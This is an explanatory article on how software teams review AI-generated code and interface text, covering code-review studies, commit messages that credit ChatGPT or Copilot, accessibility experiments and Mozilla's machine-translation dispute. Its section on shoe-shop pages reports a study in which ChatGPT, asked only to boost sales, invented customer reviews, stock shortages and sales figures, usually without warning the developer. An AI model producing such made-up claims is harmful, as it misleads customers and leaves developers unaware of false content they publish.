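# Human review of AI-generated code and interface text in software teams

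## What code review is and what it caught before generated code

Code review, or peer review, is the examination of a proposed change to a program by someone other than the change's author. Its formal ancestor is the code inspection, which Michael Fagan described in 1976 and in which a group held a scheduled meeting to go through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and most organisations have since moved to a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues read the change when it suits them and comment in a software tool. Google requires such a review for every change, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 25,000 developers there made over 20,000 changes each workday.

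Developers now use generative AI tools to produce some of the code, documentation, translations, and text for buttons and error messages that they submit. This content often goes through a review process that teams built for checking each other's work. It is hard to tell from a project's records how well that process works for generated content. The records may show that someone approved a change, but not whether that person read it carefully, and even a careful reader can miss an error.

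### One small change, from edit to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop adds a discount for members. Customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, and those at level 5 or above should get 25%. She writes the code and a line of text for the checkout page, "Members save 25%". But the code checks whether the level is greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get nothing, and the text promises every member a discount that only those at level 5 or above receive. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues planted this coding mistake in an experiment on reviewers (*First Come First Served*, 2022). The checkout text is invented for illustration.

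The author checks her own change first. She compiles the program, a step that fails if the code breaks the programming language's rules, then opens the checkout page and tries a customer at level 3 and another at level 5. Both get the right discount. She knows better than anyone what she meant to build, but she tests only the cases she has thought of. She then saves the change as a commit, with a message describing it, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared project.

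In many projects, the pull request triggers automated tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are good at catching changes that break something that used to work, provided somebody wrote a test for it. If no test includes a customer at level 2, every test passes. Sadowski and colleagues report that Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, merges a change only after reviewers approve it and an automated check confirms that the program still builds.

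Then a colleague opens the pull request and sees the old and new lines side by side. If the note above the function gives the rule as "levels 2 to 4", he can spot the contradiction without running anything. He can also judge things no test can check, such as whether the next developer will understand the code or whether the shop needs this function at all. It is harder for him to catch problems that involve code outside the displayed lines, such as another part of the shop that already applies a discount. He comments on particular lines, the author revises, and the change comes back to him. The review can end after one round if he accepts the change at once, but there is no limit on the number of rounds. When he approves, one of them merges the change.

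Approval means different things in different organisations. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, advises reviewers to approve a change if they believe it does no harm and has suitable test coverage (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015, *Investigating Code Review Quality*). Microsoft's review tool let authors submit changes without any approval. Some projects also do not follow their stated rules. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) examined over 30 mature projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did. Reviewers often leave no comments, so an approval may not show whether they read the change closely or at all. Fregnan and colleagues found that only about 12% of 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects had received a review comment from a person.

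### Why tests miss faulty wording

The checkout label compiles and passes the tests. A compiler treats the text between quotation marks as data, so it accepts both "Members save 25%" and "Members save up to 25%". A developer can write a test that compares the label with an expected text, but she will normally copy that text from the label, so the test passes even if the label is wrong.

Other interface text has the same problem. Software can flag an image that lacks a description for screen readers, but a fluent description of the wrong thing passes the same check. It can also confirm that every message has a German version, but not that the German is right. The author and the reviewer have to catch these errors, which is one reason a developer might explicitly ask colleagues to judge generated labels. Reviewers are not ideally placed to do this, because they usually see a label among lines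 of code rather than on the page where a customer will read it.

Researchers studying code review have given little attention to faults in the text that users see. The classification that Beller and colleagues used covers developers' comments and names in the code, and treats corrections to them as having no effect on what the program does. It has no separate category for user-facing text.

### What teams want from review

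Defects are the first thing developers and managers mention, though far from the only thing. In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, reported on reviewing at Microsoft, where they watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers and then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of each group. Code improvement came close behind, first for 39% of programmers and 31% of managers. By this they meant better readability, more consistency or the removal of dead code, with no error to correct. Another 17% of programmers put first the chance that a colleague would suggest a better solution, a reason that only four managers mentioned at all. (With the less popular reasons included, the programmers' first choices add up to more than 100%, so some presumably ranked several reasons equal.)

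Interviewees described social benefits of code review. All but one talked about learning from reviews, although the interviewers did not ask about it. Some authors of code changes added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that the whole team would hear about the change. Managers hoped to train "backup developers" for parts of a program that only one or two experts understood, and a senior developer with more than 30 years in the industry thought routine review had made people less protective of their code. Only 6% of programmers gave sharing responsibility in this way as their first motive for review.

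Google adopted code review for a different reason. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand. A review can meet that aim without finding a bug, so the number of errors caught measures only part of its value.

### What reviewers delivered

Reviewers' comments match these priorities rather poorly. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads at Microsoft. Code improvements made up 29%, and questions and answers about the purpose of the change were the next largest group. Defects made up 14%, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition; five comments concerned security. The sample included only threads with at least two comments, so it omits remarks that an author addressed without replying.

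Their explanation is that finding defects takes the most understanding of the code, and reviewers often lack it. In the survey, 91% of programmers said they needed longer to review files they did not know. Commenting on formatting takes very little understanding, and several interviewees complained that colleagues did this but missed real mistakes.

A second Microsoft figure became better known, partly because of the title of the paper it comes from. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least 50% concern long-term maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives no sample size. A share of comments is also not a detection rate, as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, so the 15% figure does not support the claim in the paper's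 title. If a reviewer finds the only defect in a change and leaves nine other comments about naming, only 10% of the comments point to a defect, even though the reviewer missed nothing.

Czerwonka and colleagues report that reviewers gave more useful comments on code they had reviewed before. Developers whose code was under review found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments were noticeably less useful when a review covered 20 or more files.

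Beller and colleagues compared the code before and after review, rather than looking only at the comments. They classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects, ConQAT (a toolkit for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a program that simulates molecules), as either functional or evolvability changes. Functional changes alter what the software does. Evolvability changes make the code easier to maintain without changing its behaviour, by restructuring it, tidying its layout or correcting comments and names.

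About a quarter of the changes were functional (19%, 25% and 31% in the three samples). *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for a functional share of 15%, but the work itself reports 25%. Even 25% may be too high, because the classifiers chose "functional" whenever a change fitted both groups. Edits to code comments alone made up 20% of all changes.

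Between 10% and 22% of the changes were not made in response to a written comment, and ConQAT's developers said that these were almost always the author's own idea. They occurred only where the reviewer had also asked for something, so a few comments may be enough to make an author look at the code again. Authors and reviewers dropped between 7% and 35% of the suggestions.

### How many reviewers find a known fault

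The simplest way to measure how often reviewers miss faults is to plant some in the code. Fregnan and colleagues gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, five short Java files containing two seeded faults. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. Neither team mentioned the faults beforehand.

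| Experiment | Seeded fault | Reviewers | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Discount rule leaves out level 2 | 106 | 52 (49%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" gives UK orders the wrong shipping cost | 106 | 50 (47%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Ordinary bug: an unhandled boundary case | 146 | 76 (52%) |
| Braz and colleagues | A user's text goes unchecked into a database query | 80 | 52 (65%) |
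| Braz and colleagues | The program accepts a negative amount | 66 | 14 (21%) |

About half of the reviewers found an ordinary fault in a short piece of code, and 30 of the 106 in the discount experiment found neither of the two faults. Everyday rates could be lower, because both teams excluded people who had plainly not engaged with the task, and workplaces have no such filter. They could also be higher, because the participants did not know the code, and a colleague who does would probably do better.

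Reviewers were more likely to find the discount fault when it was in the first file (34 of 56) than when it was in the last (18 of 50). They also gave the first file more attention, keeping it on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Position had no significant effect on whether they found the missing "break". Most participants thought the position had not affected them.

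Braz and colleagues tested attention more directly. After the first review, they told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the database flaw, 13 found it this time. Several said they had been reading for good programming practice and had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative amount found it on the second look. In all, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) missed their flaw even after the warning.

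Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real project. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) notes that some earlier studies counted the defects found in review without following the longer-term effect. Kononenko and colleagues worked backwards from Mozilla's bug fixes, using an algorithm to find the earlier change that had last touched the lines each fix removed. By this method, 54% of reviewed changes in 2013 had introduced a bug. The tracing is rough, since a manual check found that 9% of the candidates were false alarms and the algorithm ignores fixes that only add lines. The 54% is also not the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because it leaves out the bugs they stopped before the merge.

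Reviewers are more likely to catch defects under some conditions than others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. The study assembled the two groups separately, so their relative sizes don't show how often reviewers catch such defects. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when the review took longer and when the two developers had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch one when the change spread over many directories or the developer had done many reviews.

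These studies date from before generative AI was common in programming. A tool's output can give reviewers a further reason to relax because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. This bias can affect an author who submits generated code without reading it fully, or a reviewer who leaves the close reading to an AI tool.

Reviewers already seem to be moving away from close reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company, and 71% of those who answered the question said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Interviewees who trusted AI review to clear up many of the defects were more comfortable reviewing at that level, while others worried about relying on it too much. The discount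 that skips level 2 is the kind of low-level mistake that about half of human reviewers caught when they were still looking for it.

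## A commit that asked colleagues to judge ChatGPT's labels

A developer who is unsure about generated content can ask colleagues a specific question about it. One developer did this while working on the web interface of Deephaven, a system for analysing live data. During ChatGPT's first year or so, the developer rewrote some labels and hint text (short explanations of what to type in a field) and described the process in a commit message. ChatGPT had helped to "brainstorm improvements" based on the Human Interface Guidelines, Apple's advice on designing apps. The developer had then edited the suggestions by hand and asked teammates: "Review and let me know if you think any are worse or weird."

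Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) quote this message in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* but give neither the labels nor any replies. They searched commit messages, code comments and documentation, but not pull request discussions, where a colleague would normally answer. The teammates may have found a bad label, approved them all or never looked. The project very probably merged the change in some form, because Xiao and colleagues searched the main version of each project. But a merge wouldn't show that anyone had read the labels carefully, since the developer had only asked to hear from people who disliked something.

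Reviewers can judge "worse" fairly easily because a code review shows the old and new wording side by side. To spot something "weird", they only need to know the language and the product. Neither word covers accuracy, and following style advice can make an accurate label false. In a 2025 talk for developers, two of Apple's interface writers said the advice they give most often is to simplify. Suppose the shop in the earlier example had the correct text "Members save up to 25%", and ChatGPT shortened it to "Members save 25%". The new label reads well, and a teammate who didn't know the discount rule would have no reason to object.

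Automated tests would not have shown whether the labels were good either. In May 2024, Deephaven's pull requests went through unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which operate the whole program as a user would. An end-to-end test that finds a button by its old label will fail when the label changes, whether the new label is better or worse.

### How often developers asked

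Xiao and colleagues looked for what they call self-admitted use of generative AI, meaning places where developers state that a tool produced some of a project's content. They started with 207,062 GitHub repositories, then removed archived projects, projects with a single contributor or no published release, and the smallest and least active quarter. This left 14,785. The abstract refers to more than 200,000 repositories, but the researchers searched for mentions of AI only in the ones that remained.

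A script searched for the names ChatGPT and Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and returned 3,004 matches. Many had nothing to do with generated content, so the researchers read the matches and kept 1,292, from 156 repositories. Only about 1% of the projects therefore contained an admission of AI use that the search could find. The sorting was fairly reliable, since two researchers who labelled 341 matches separately disagreed on only 14.

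Most of the 1,292 mentions are near-copies. A thousand come from the web interface of PancakeSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where developers reused pull request descriptions generated by a Copilot feature as commit messages. Eight more mentions, in other projects, concern the same feature. Xiao and colleagues set these 1,008 aside while developing their categories, which they based on the other 284. They sorted each mention by the task the tool had performed and by the developer's purpose in mentioning it. Five of the categories relate to review or interface text.

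| Category | Sorted by | What it covers | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | Task | Turning text into another language, including interface text | 49 |
| Label revision | Task | Improving the wording of labels | 8 |
| Refactor, review or improve | Purpose | Marking generated content that needs any of these | 11 |
| Warning | Purpose | Cautioning about possible problems | 10 |
| To-do note | Purpose | Recording work that remains | 2 |

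Xiao and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that developers were "often requesting peer review" of generated content. At most 11 mentions could be such requests, and the category they come from also includes code that an author has marked for restructuring, perhaps as a private reminder. Xiao and colleagues quote only two developers who asked other people for help.

The table also suggests that developers usually added generated text without recording a request for a check. Translation and label revision together account for 57 mentions, so even if all 11 requests had concerned text, most of those mentions would have come without one. The developers may have asked for a check elsewhere, such as in the pull request or in conversation.

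### Why a developer might want a second opinion

The Deephaven developer did not explain the request. Xiao and colleagues quote another developer who did not really explain theirs either. In a comment in a C# file, that developer wrote that ChatGPT had generated some code in R, a language for statistics, from an existing Python version. The developer invited anyone who could turn it into "more readable or more sensible code" to get in touch or open a pull request.

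This developer may have known Python better than R and been unable to judge the result, but did not say so. Asking for "more readable" code suggests that they had read it and disliked it. The request also came late, since the R code was already in the project when the search found it and would stay there if nobody answered.

Another developer did admit to being unable to judge the output, but asked nobody to check it. The documentation for their Minecraft add-on cites "limited proficiency in English" and says ChatGPT supplied all the English translations, "including this sentence". A reader could take that as an invitation to report mistakes or as an apology. A developer on a different project noted that ChatGPT had improved the list of changes from "my broken English input", again without asking for a check. Both developers had good reason to want a second reader, but neither example is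 evidence that developers in this position ask for one.

*TODO* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026) examines comments in which doubt and a request for checking are more closely linked. Al Mujahid and Imran collected 6,540 distinct comments that referred to AI tools, written between November 2022 and July 2025 in public Python and JavaScript projects. They kept those containing a marker such as "TODO" or "FIXME", which programmers use to flag unfinished work, and 81 remained after they discarded false matches. In 34 of the 81, developers expressed uncertainty about generated content that might need checking or revising later.

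Some of these developers gave their reasons. One kept a function that Copilot had suggested and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". (A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for finding text.) Another had tried Copilot's validators, which check whether input is acceptable, but wanted someone to verify them because code that works now may not work "all the time". A third gave no reason and wrote only "AI Generated, please check the fields."

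The "please" suggests another reader, but most of the quoted notes could equally be reminders to the author. Al Mujahid and Imran kept only comments with a marker of unfinished work, so they were bound to find a lot of doubt. The 81 comments are about 1% of those they started with, and 34 out of 81 doesn't show that developers doubt two-fifths of what AI tools give them.

Labels are difficult to review in a different way, because a developer can understand every word of a label and still have no test to run on it. This is the most plausible explanation for the Deephaven request. The developer had edited ChatGPT's suggestions, so could evidently judge them to some degree, but lacked the reaction of someone who had not been choosing between versions. However, the developer did not mention tests, and may have asked simply because the team always discusses wording.

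Asking colleagues to judge the labels can also spread responsibility. If two teammates have read the labels and raised no objection, the person who relied on ChatGPT is not solely responsible when a user complains. This motive is a guess. None of the developers quoted in either study gives it as a reason, though few people would put it in a commit message. Few of the Microsoft programmers whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed ranked shared responsibility as their main motive for ordinary review.

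Developers may also name an AI tool for reasons unrelated to review. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues point out in *Developers and generative AI* that such mentions tell others how the content was produced, which can matter for licensing or trust. A commit message that credits ChatGPT is therefore a request for review only if the developer asks for one.

### Checking the first few

In a Microsoft-led project that supports the company's .NET programming tools, Copilot had supplied text explaining the options in a configuration file. One developer reported checking some of this text instead of asking others to check it, writing, "I checked the first few, and they were correct."

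This is franker than most commit messages, and it could help a reviewer by showing which descriptions the author had not checked. But it is weak evidence about the unchecked descriptions. Suppose Copilot had written 30 descriptions and three of them, scattered at random, were wrong. The chance that the first three are all correct is 27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28, or about 72%, so an author who stops there will usually find no errors. Checking ten would lower the chance of missing all three errors to about 28%.

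The order of the list also matters. If the author checks only the beginning and the reviewer's attention fades towards the end, as it did in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, both give the last descriptions the least scrutiny.

The Deephaven developer seems to have done more, since editing suggestions usually involves reading them. We don't know how many labels the developer edited or how heavily. If a teammate found a label weird, the developer might have written the odd phrase, rather than ChatGPT.

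### What eight developers said they do

Xiao and colleagues also asked developers how they treat generated content before it enters a project. They approached people connected with 12 projects that had written policies or advice on AI use, posting on some of the projects' discussion pages and contacting 30 developers directly. Eight people replied.

Three of the eight named code review and licence checks as important steps for generated content. Some said they relied on automated tests or tools that measure code quality, and one thought it important to add a comment about how the content was generated. Xiao and colleagues conclude from these answers that developers are more likely to review generated content than handwritten code. Three people's answers are weak evidence for this, especially when those people come from a group already thinking about AI policy.

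The owner of WrongSecrets, a training project about mishandled passwords and other secrets, saw no need for an extra step, replying that everything in a pull request would get "rigorous review and testing regardless". A good argument for this position is that a wrong discount costs the shop the same amount whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the condition. A team that reads handwritten code carelessly also won't become safe by treating generated code as a special case.

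Reviewing everything to the same standard depends on the ordinary review being as rigorous as the owner believes, and the experiments with seeded faults give some reason to doubt that. Reviewers also can't tell from an equal standard where the author's understanding was weak. They would want to know, for instance, if the person submitting a regular expression had no idea what it did.

Another respondent suggested that contributors disclose what percentage of their work AI had produced. The respondent thought this could reduce "noise PRs" (worthless pull requests) and make reviewing more efficient. A percentage would be less useful to a reviewer than the Deephaven message, in which the committer identified the generated text and asked a question about it. All eight respondents described what they do or would like others to do, and Xiao and colleagues did not observe any of their reviews.

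### Telling reviewers what feedback is wanted

Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, found that four of 22 guides to writing pull requests advise authors to state what kind of feedback they want. They examined whether authors who follow this advice get different reviews, using about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, all with a reviewer other than the author. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to identify what each description contained. They checked 100 descriptions by hand and found that, on average, 85% of the elements the model reported were present.

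In about 16% of the pull requests, developers stated what feedback they wanted. These pull requests drew more comments and went through slightly more rounds of revision, but they also waited longer for a first response and took longer to close. Pirouzkhah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more deeply, which fits their finding that projects were more likely to merge these changes. In the accompanying survey, however, developers rated a statement of the feedback wanted among the elements that least often mattered to them.

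The effect on merging is smaller than it first appears. Pirouzkhah and colleagues report that pull requests with a feedback request were "64–72% more likely" to be merged, but these figures are increases in the odds, the number of pull requests merged for each one refused. If a project merges 80% of its pull requests, the odds are 4 to 1. Raising the odds by 72% makes them 6.88 to 1, which raises the share merged to about 87%. The reported increases also differ, without explanation, from those implied by the published coefficients. The paper defines each odds ratio as the exponential of the model's coefficient, which gives increases of about 55% and 39%. With the lower figure, the share merged in the example would rise to about 85%.

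The request itself may not be the cause. Authors more often stated the feedback they wanted when they belonged to the project's core team or when the change was large or had many commits. Adjusting for the size of the change, the number of commits and several other factors weakens the link with comments by about a third. Authors who ask good questions may also answer comments faster or choose better reviewers, which the statistical models would not fully capture. Together, the six elements of a description that the researchers tested explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the number of comments.

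Pirouzkhah and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, and more comments do not necessarily mean more errors caught. The pull requests they studied also date from 2019 or earlier, before generative AI was in common use.

The experiment by Braz and colleagues addresses that question more directly. After being told that the code contained a vulnerability, many reviewers found the database flaw they had missed, but few found the negative-amount flaw. A second look alone might have helped a little, but the gap between the two flaws suggests that directing people's attention works much better for some faults than for others.

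On that evidence, the wording of the Deephaven request probably mattered. Teammates who took it literally would have read for tone and clarity. If the developer had asked them to compare each label with what the button or field does, they would have been more likely to notice a label that read well but was wrong. That check would also have been far more work because they would have had to open the program.

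### What voluntary admissions leave out

Xiao and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound on AI use. Their search would have missed developers who pasted in ChatGPT's code without mentioning it, wrote only "AI", or named another tool. Developers may be more willing to disclose using AI for translation than for a program's central logic, which could partly account for the 49 translations. Strict project policies may also have discouraged disclosure.

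Requests for review are even harder to count this way. Developers can ask a colleague in person, in the team's chat or by tagging them in the pull request, and none of these requests would have entered the data. The 11 marked passages therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers want a second opinion on generated content. The count may also be biased upward, because developers who record that they used ChatGPT are probably more careful than average and more inclined to ask for review.

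The evidence is also getting old. Xiao and colleagues published the journal version in 2026, but they selected their repositories in February 2024 and did not search for later tools such as the coding agent Claude Code. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses a newer and far larger dataset of 35,361 code comments that mention AI use and 12,996 later commit messages, but it also depends on developers choosing to mention the tool.

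## Faulty interface text that developers did not notice

Asking colleagues about a generated label, as the Deephaven developer did, only helps if they can see what is wrong with it. To see the fault, they may need to compare the label with the surrounding screen, the picture it describes or the facts about the product.

### A button that reads well on its own

In an invented example, an online shop lets customers cancel an order by clicking a link, which opens a window with the question "Cancel this order?" and two buttons, "Keep order" and "Cancel order". The developer asks ChatGPT for shorter labels. It suggests "Cancel" for the first button and "Continue" for the second, both very common labels in software. The "Cancel" button now closes the window and leaves the order in place, so a customer who clicks it to cancel the order still receives the parcel two days later.

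The developer wrote the code behind the buttons, so she reads "Cancel" in its usual sense, "close this window", and sees no problem. She could catch the fault by opening the page and pretending to be a customer who wants to cancel the order, but that is hard to do when she already knows which button to press.

The programmer reviewing the pull request sees "Keep order" change to "Cancel", perhaps next to a name such as "closeButton", which makes the new label look right. The review tool may not show the question above the buttons, because that text hasn't changed. The reviewer would probably notice the fault if he ran the program or wondered why anyone would replace a clear label with a vaguer one.

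Native English speakers have no advantage in noticing the ambiguity, because English uses "cancel" for both meanings. A German translator has to choose between "Abbrechen" (to break off what you are doing) and "Stornieren" (to cancel an order). If she asks the developer which one he needs, she has found the ambiguity. If she has only a list of labels, she may guess "Stornieren" for a button that only stops the current action, and the German label will be wrong.

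A blind colleague using a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may be the first to ask what "Cancel" does, because she may hear the "Cancel" and "Continue" buttons without the question they answer. But a button can also have a hidden label that only screen readers use. If the developer changed the visible text to "Cancel" and left the hidden label as "Keep order", she hears an accurate label and has no reason to report a problem.

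Any of these people would have a good chance of catching the fault if someone asked them to cancel an order on the running page.

### Shop pages with made-up customer reviews

In other cases, the reader needs to know a fact about the business to notice the fault. For *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) recruited people online who knew some web development and had them use ChatGPT to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop. Ten built a product page for the shop's own trainer, "The Schu", and ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page to sell more of the shoes or attract more subscribers.

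The researchers looked for deceptive designs, meaning wording or layout that interferes with a customer's free and informed choice. Six of the 20 first versions contained any. After the two rounds of improvement, all 20 did, with one to nine types per page and an average of five.

The published counts add up to 101 instances in the final pages, 55 of which were mainly a matter of wording. These 55 were 18 discounts, 11 customer endorsements, 11 limited-time messages, seven claims of low stock, six claims of high demand and two messages that shamed people for declining an offer. ChatGPT had no information about the shop's stock or customers, so it made these details up.

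The figure of 20 out of 20 depends on a broad definition. The most common layout pattern, with 17 instances, made one option more visually prominent, which many shops would regard as ordinary advertising. A discount is also not false if the shop honours it, but invented customer reviews are much harder to defend.

ChatGPT did not mention possible problems in 16 of the 20 conversations. The clearest caution in the other four concerned a pre-ticked newsletter box, which ChatGPT wrote "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In another conversation it advised changing the reviews to match real customer feedback, "if available". Its replies were more explicit about its methods. One explained to a participant that a countdown or a "few left" message would create a fear of missing out. Participants who read the replies therefore had some of the information they needed to object.

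Most participants did not object to the page. Seventeen were satisfied or very satisfied with it, and 17 thought the person who had prompted ChatGPT should be responsible for any consequences. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the design, nine rated it positively, five were neutral and six rated it negatively. Four of those six mentioned problems such as fake reviews or pressure on customers.

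These answers don't show how many people failed to notice the false text. One participant called the design legitimate, "although the one I developed invents fake reviews", so that person had noticed and didn't mind. Participants also had little reason to worry about misleading customers, because the customers were fictional.

The rules of the experiment also made correction difficult. Participants could not edit the code by hand, and the researchers excluded sessions in which someone named a specific design element or told ChatGPT to perform an operation such as "remove", so asking it to remove the fake reviews would have broken the rules. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT could produce such text without being asked, but weak evidence about how often a developer would correct it.

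In a real shop, the code's author might know that a new product has no reviews yet, but a colleague reading the code might assume that the marketing department had supplied the reviews. ChatGPT suggested the sentence "Over 10,000 units sold!" to one participant. It contains nothing a programmer would recognise as a mistake, so a reviewer has to ask where the number came from.

Other models produced similar designs. Krauß and colleagues reused the prompts from five sessions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages contained two to six types of deceptive design and Gemini's contained none to two, although Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined 1,080 shop components, such as search features, from four models and found at least one deceptive design in 603 of them (56%), counting only designs that at least two annotators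 had identified. Newer models may behave differently.

### Image descriptions left blank

A developer who can see an image never needs the written description that screen readers speak aloud, so its absence is easy to overlook.

In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers four tasks based on real requests from the Kubernetes and BBC News website projects. Almost all were students, and 14 did not know the main international guidelines for accessible websites. Each developer used Copilot on one site and no AI on the other. One task, improving an image for search engines, required writing a description of the image, but the instructions did not mention accessibility.

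None of the 16 participants asked Copilot for accessible code, including the two who knew the guidelines. Copilot sometimes supplied an empty description field with a comment telling the developer to add the text. In other cases it used a placeholder and explained in the chat that the developer should replace it. Participants pasted the code and left descriptions blank, and some deleted form labels that Copilot had included. Overall, the pages they made with Copilot were not significantly better or worse than those they made without it.

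Developers leave an image's description blank to mark the image as decorative, so that screen readers skip it. Automated checkers therefore accept a blank description, even if the image is a chart or a news photograph. Pasting Copilot's empty field removes the warning that a missing field would trigger, without describing the image.

This fault, unlike the one in the "Cancel" button, is easier to see in the code than on the page. A sighted colleague who opens the page sees the image and notices nothing wrong. A screen-reader user may hear nothing and not know the image is there. If the developer has left Copilot's comment in the code, a reviewer reading the changed lines can see that a step is unfinished.

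Mowar and colleagues then built CodeA11y, a Copilot extension. It instructs the model to write accessible code even when the developer hasn't asked, gives the model the results of an automated accessibility checker so that it can suggest fixes, and reminds the developer when some work must still be done by hand.

Another 20 developers, again mostly unfamiliar with accessibility guidelines, used CodeA11y on one site and ordinary Copilot on the other. The researchers didn't tell them what CodeA11y was for, and scored each result from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good).

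| Task | Average with Copilot | Average with CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Form labels | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contrast of button colours | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Image descriptions | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Link text | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Ten developers did each task with each assistant, so the average of 0.1 for image descriptions with Copilot means that nine of the ten produced an unacceptable result. CodeA11y users averaged higher, but still below an acceptable score.

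The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Mowar and colleagues report significant improvements on the first three tasks, but their p-values match one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and so reach significance on weaker evidence. In a two-sided test, only the result for form labels would be significant at the usual 5% level.

None of the developers using the CodeA11y assistant left an image description blank, but half wrote uninformative ones, a category that includes text such as "alt", the name of the field. One recalled that the assistant had hinted at adding descriptions, then said, "But I don't think I implemented that." The first eight participants saw pop-up reminders that sometimes disappeared too quickly to read. The researchers then switched to windows that stayed open, which participants paid attention to at first but later began to close.

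A reminder can get a developer to put something in an image's description field, but to write a useful description, the developer has to look at the image and work out what a person who can't see it would need to know. Uninformative text could even make a later review harder than an empty field marked "add your text here", because a field containing a word or two looks complete to a reviewer who isn't reading it closely.

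In both experiments, only the author checked the work. A second reviewer with accessibility training would probably have caught many of the blank descriptions, but another student with the same background as the author might well have approved them.

### When Mozilla's translations went live without review

Generated text can also reach users because nobody reviewed it in time. Volunteers translate the help articles on Mozilla's support site, known as SUMO. Mozilla began introducing machine translation there in August 2025, and on 22 October its translation program, sumobot, started work on the Japanese articles.

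On 4 November the leader of the Japanese volunteers, who uses the name marsf, announced the end of the group after more than 20 years of work. In the announcement, a copy of which was posted as *Japanese Mozilla volunteer translation team disbands as AI translation destroyed their work*, marsf objected that the bot did not respect the group's translation guidelines or existing translations for Japanese users. marsf also objected that it published machine translations of archived articles immediately and approved updates to other articles after 72 hours.

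Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community* adds that the bot had overwritten more than 300 articles on the live site, and that the volunteers had no control over it. Marsf called this "mass destruction of our work". The objection concerned both the quality of the translations and who had the authority to approve them.

According to comments on the discussion site Hacker News, mirrored on frontpage, the first reply came from Kiki, a Mozilla employee, who was sorry for how marsf felt about the new workflow and suggested a call to understand the problem. Some commenters thought this was a reasonable first step, while others thought it was dismissive because marsf had already listed the problems. Mozilla then held a call with volunteers on 19 November and published two articles about the system. In *Introducing the Machine Translation documentation*, Kiki described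 the articles as a way to clarify the new process.

According to Mozilla's *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?*, a bot translates an English article as soon as staff or volunteers have marked it ready. Volunteers then have seven days to approve, edit or reject the translation. If nobody acts, the support site publishes it and labels it as an AI translation. Archived articles skip the waiting period.

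According to Mozilla's *Understanding Machine Translation automated review process*, the site also records why it approved such a translation by adding a comment that nobody reviewed it "within 168 hour(s)". Unlike an ordinary approval, the comment distinguishes these translations from ones that someone reviewed. If a volunteer approves the translation, the site removes the AI label, no matter how closely that person read it.

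Seven days may be too short for a small team. The bot can process up to 12 missing or outdated articles per language per day, or 84 a week, in addition to new ones. Mozilla's *What's up with SUMO* (2026) reports that there were 45 reviewers for all non-English articles in the second half of 2025. It also acknowledges that the bot's introduction had "bumps" and that volunteers were worried about quality and trust.

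It also reports that "content freshness" in the main languages rose from 38% to 96%. In Mozilla's documentation, a translation counts as stale when it is more than six months behind the English version. The increase helps people who previously had only old instructions, but freshness measures how current the translations are, not how many errors they contain.

### A correct translation that was wrong for Italian readers

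Volunteers did catch some faults. In *Community call* (kelimutu, 2025), a forum thread about the new system, the volunteer who maintains the Italian articles said the bot translated new articles quite accurately but, when updating articles, changed passages it should have left alone. It had deleted a link he had added to explain the technical term "tenant" and turned the names of interface items back into English.

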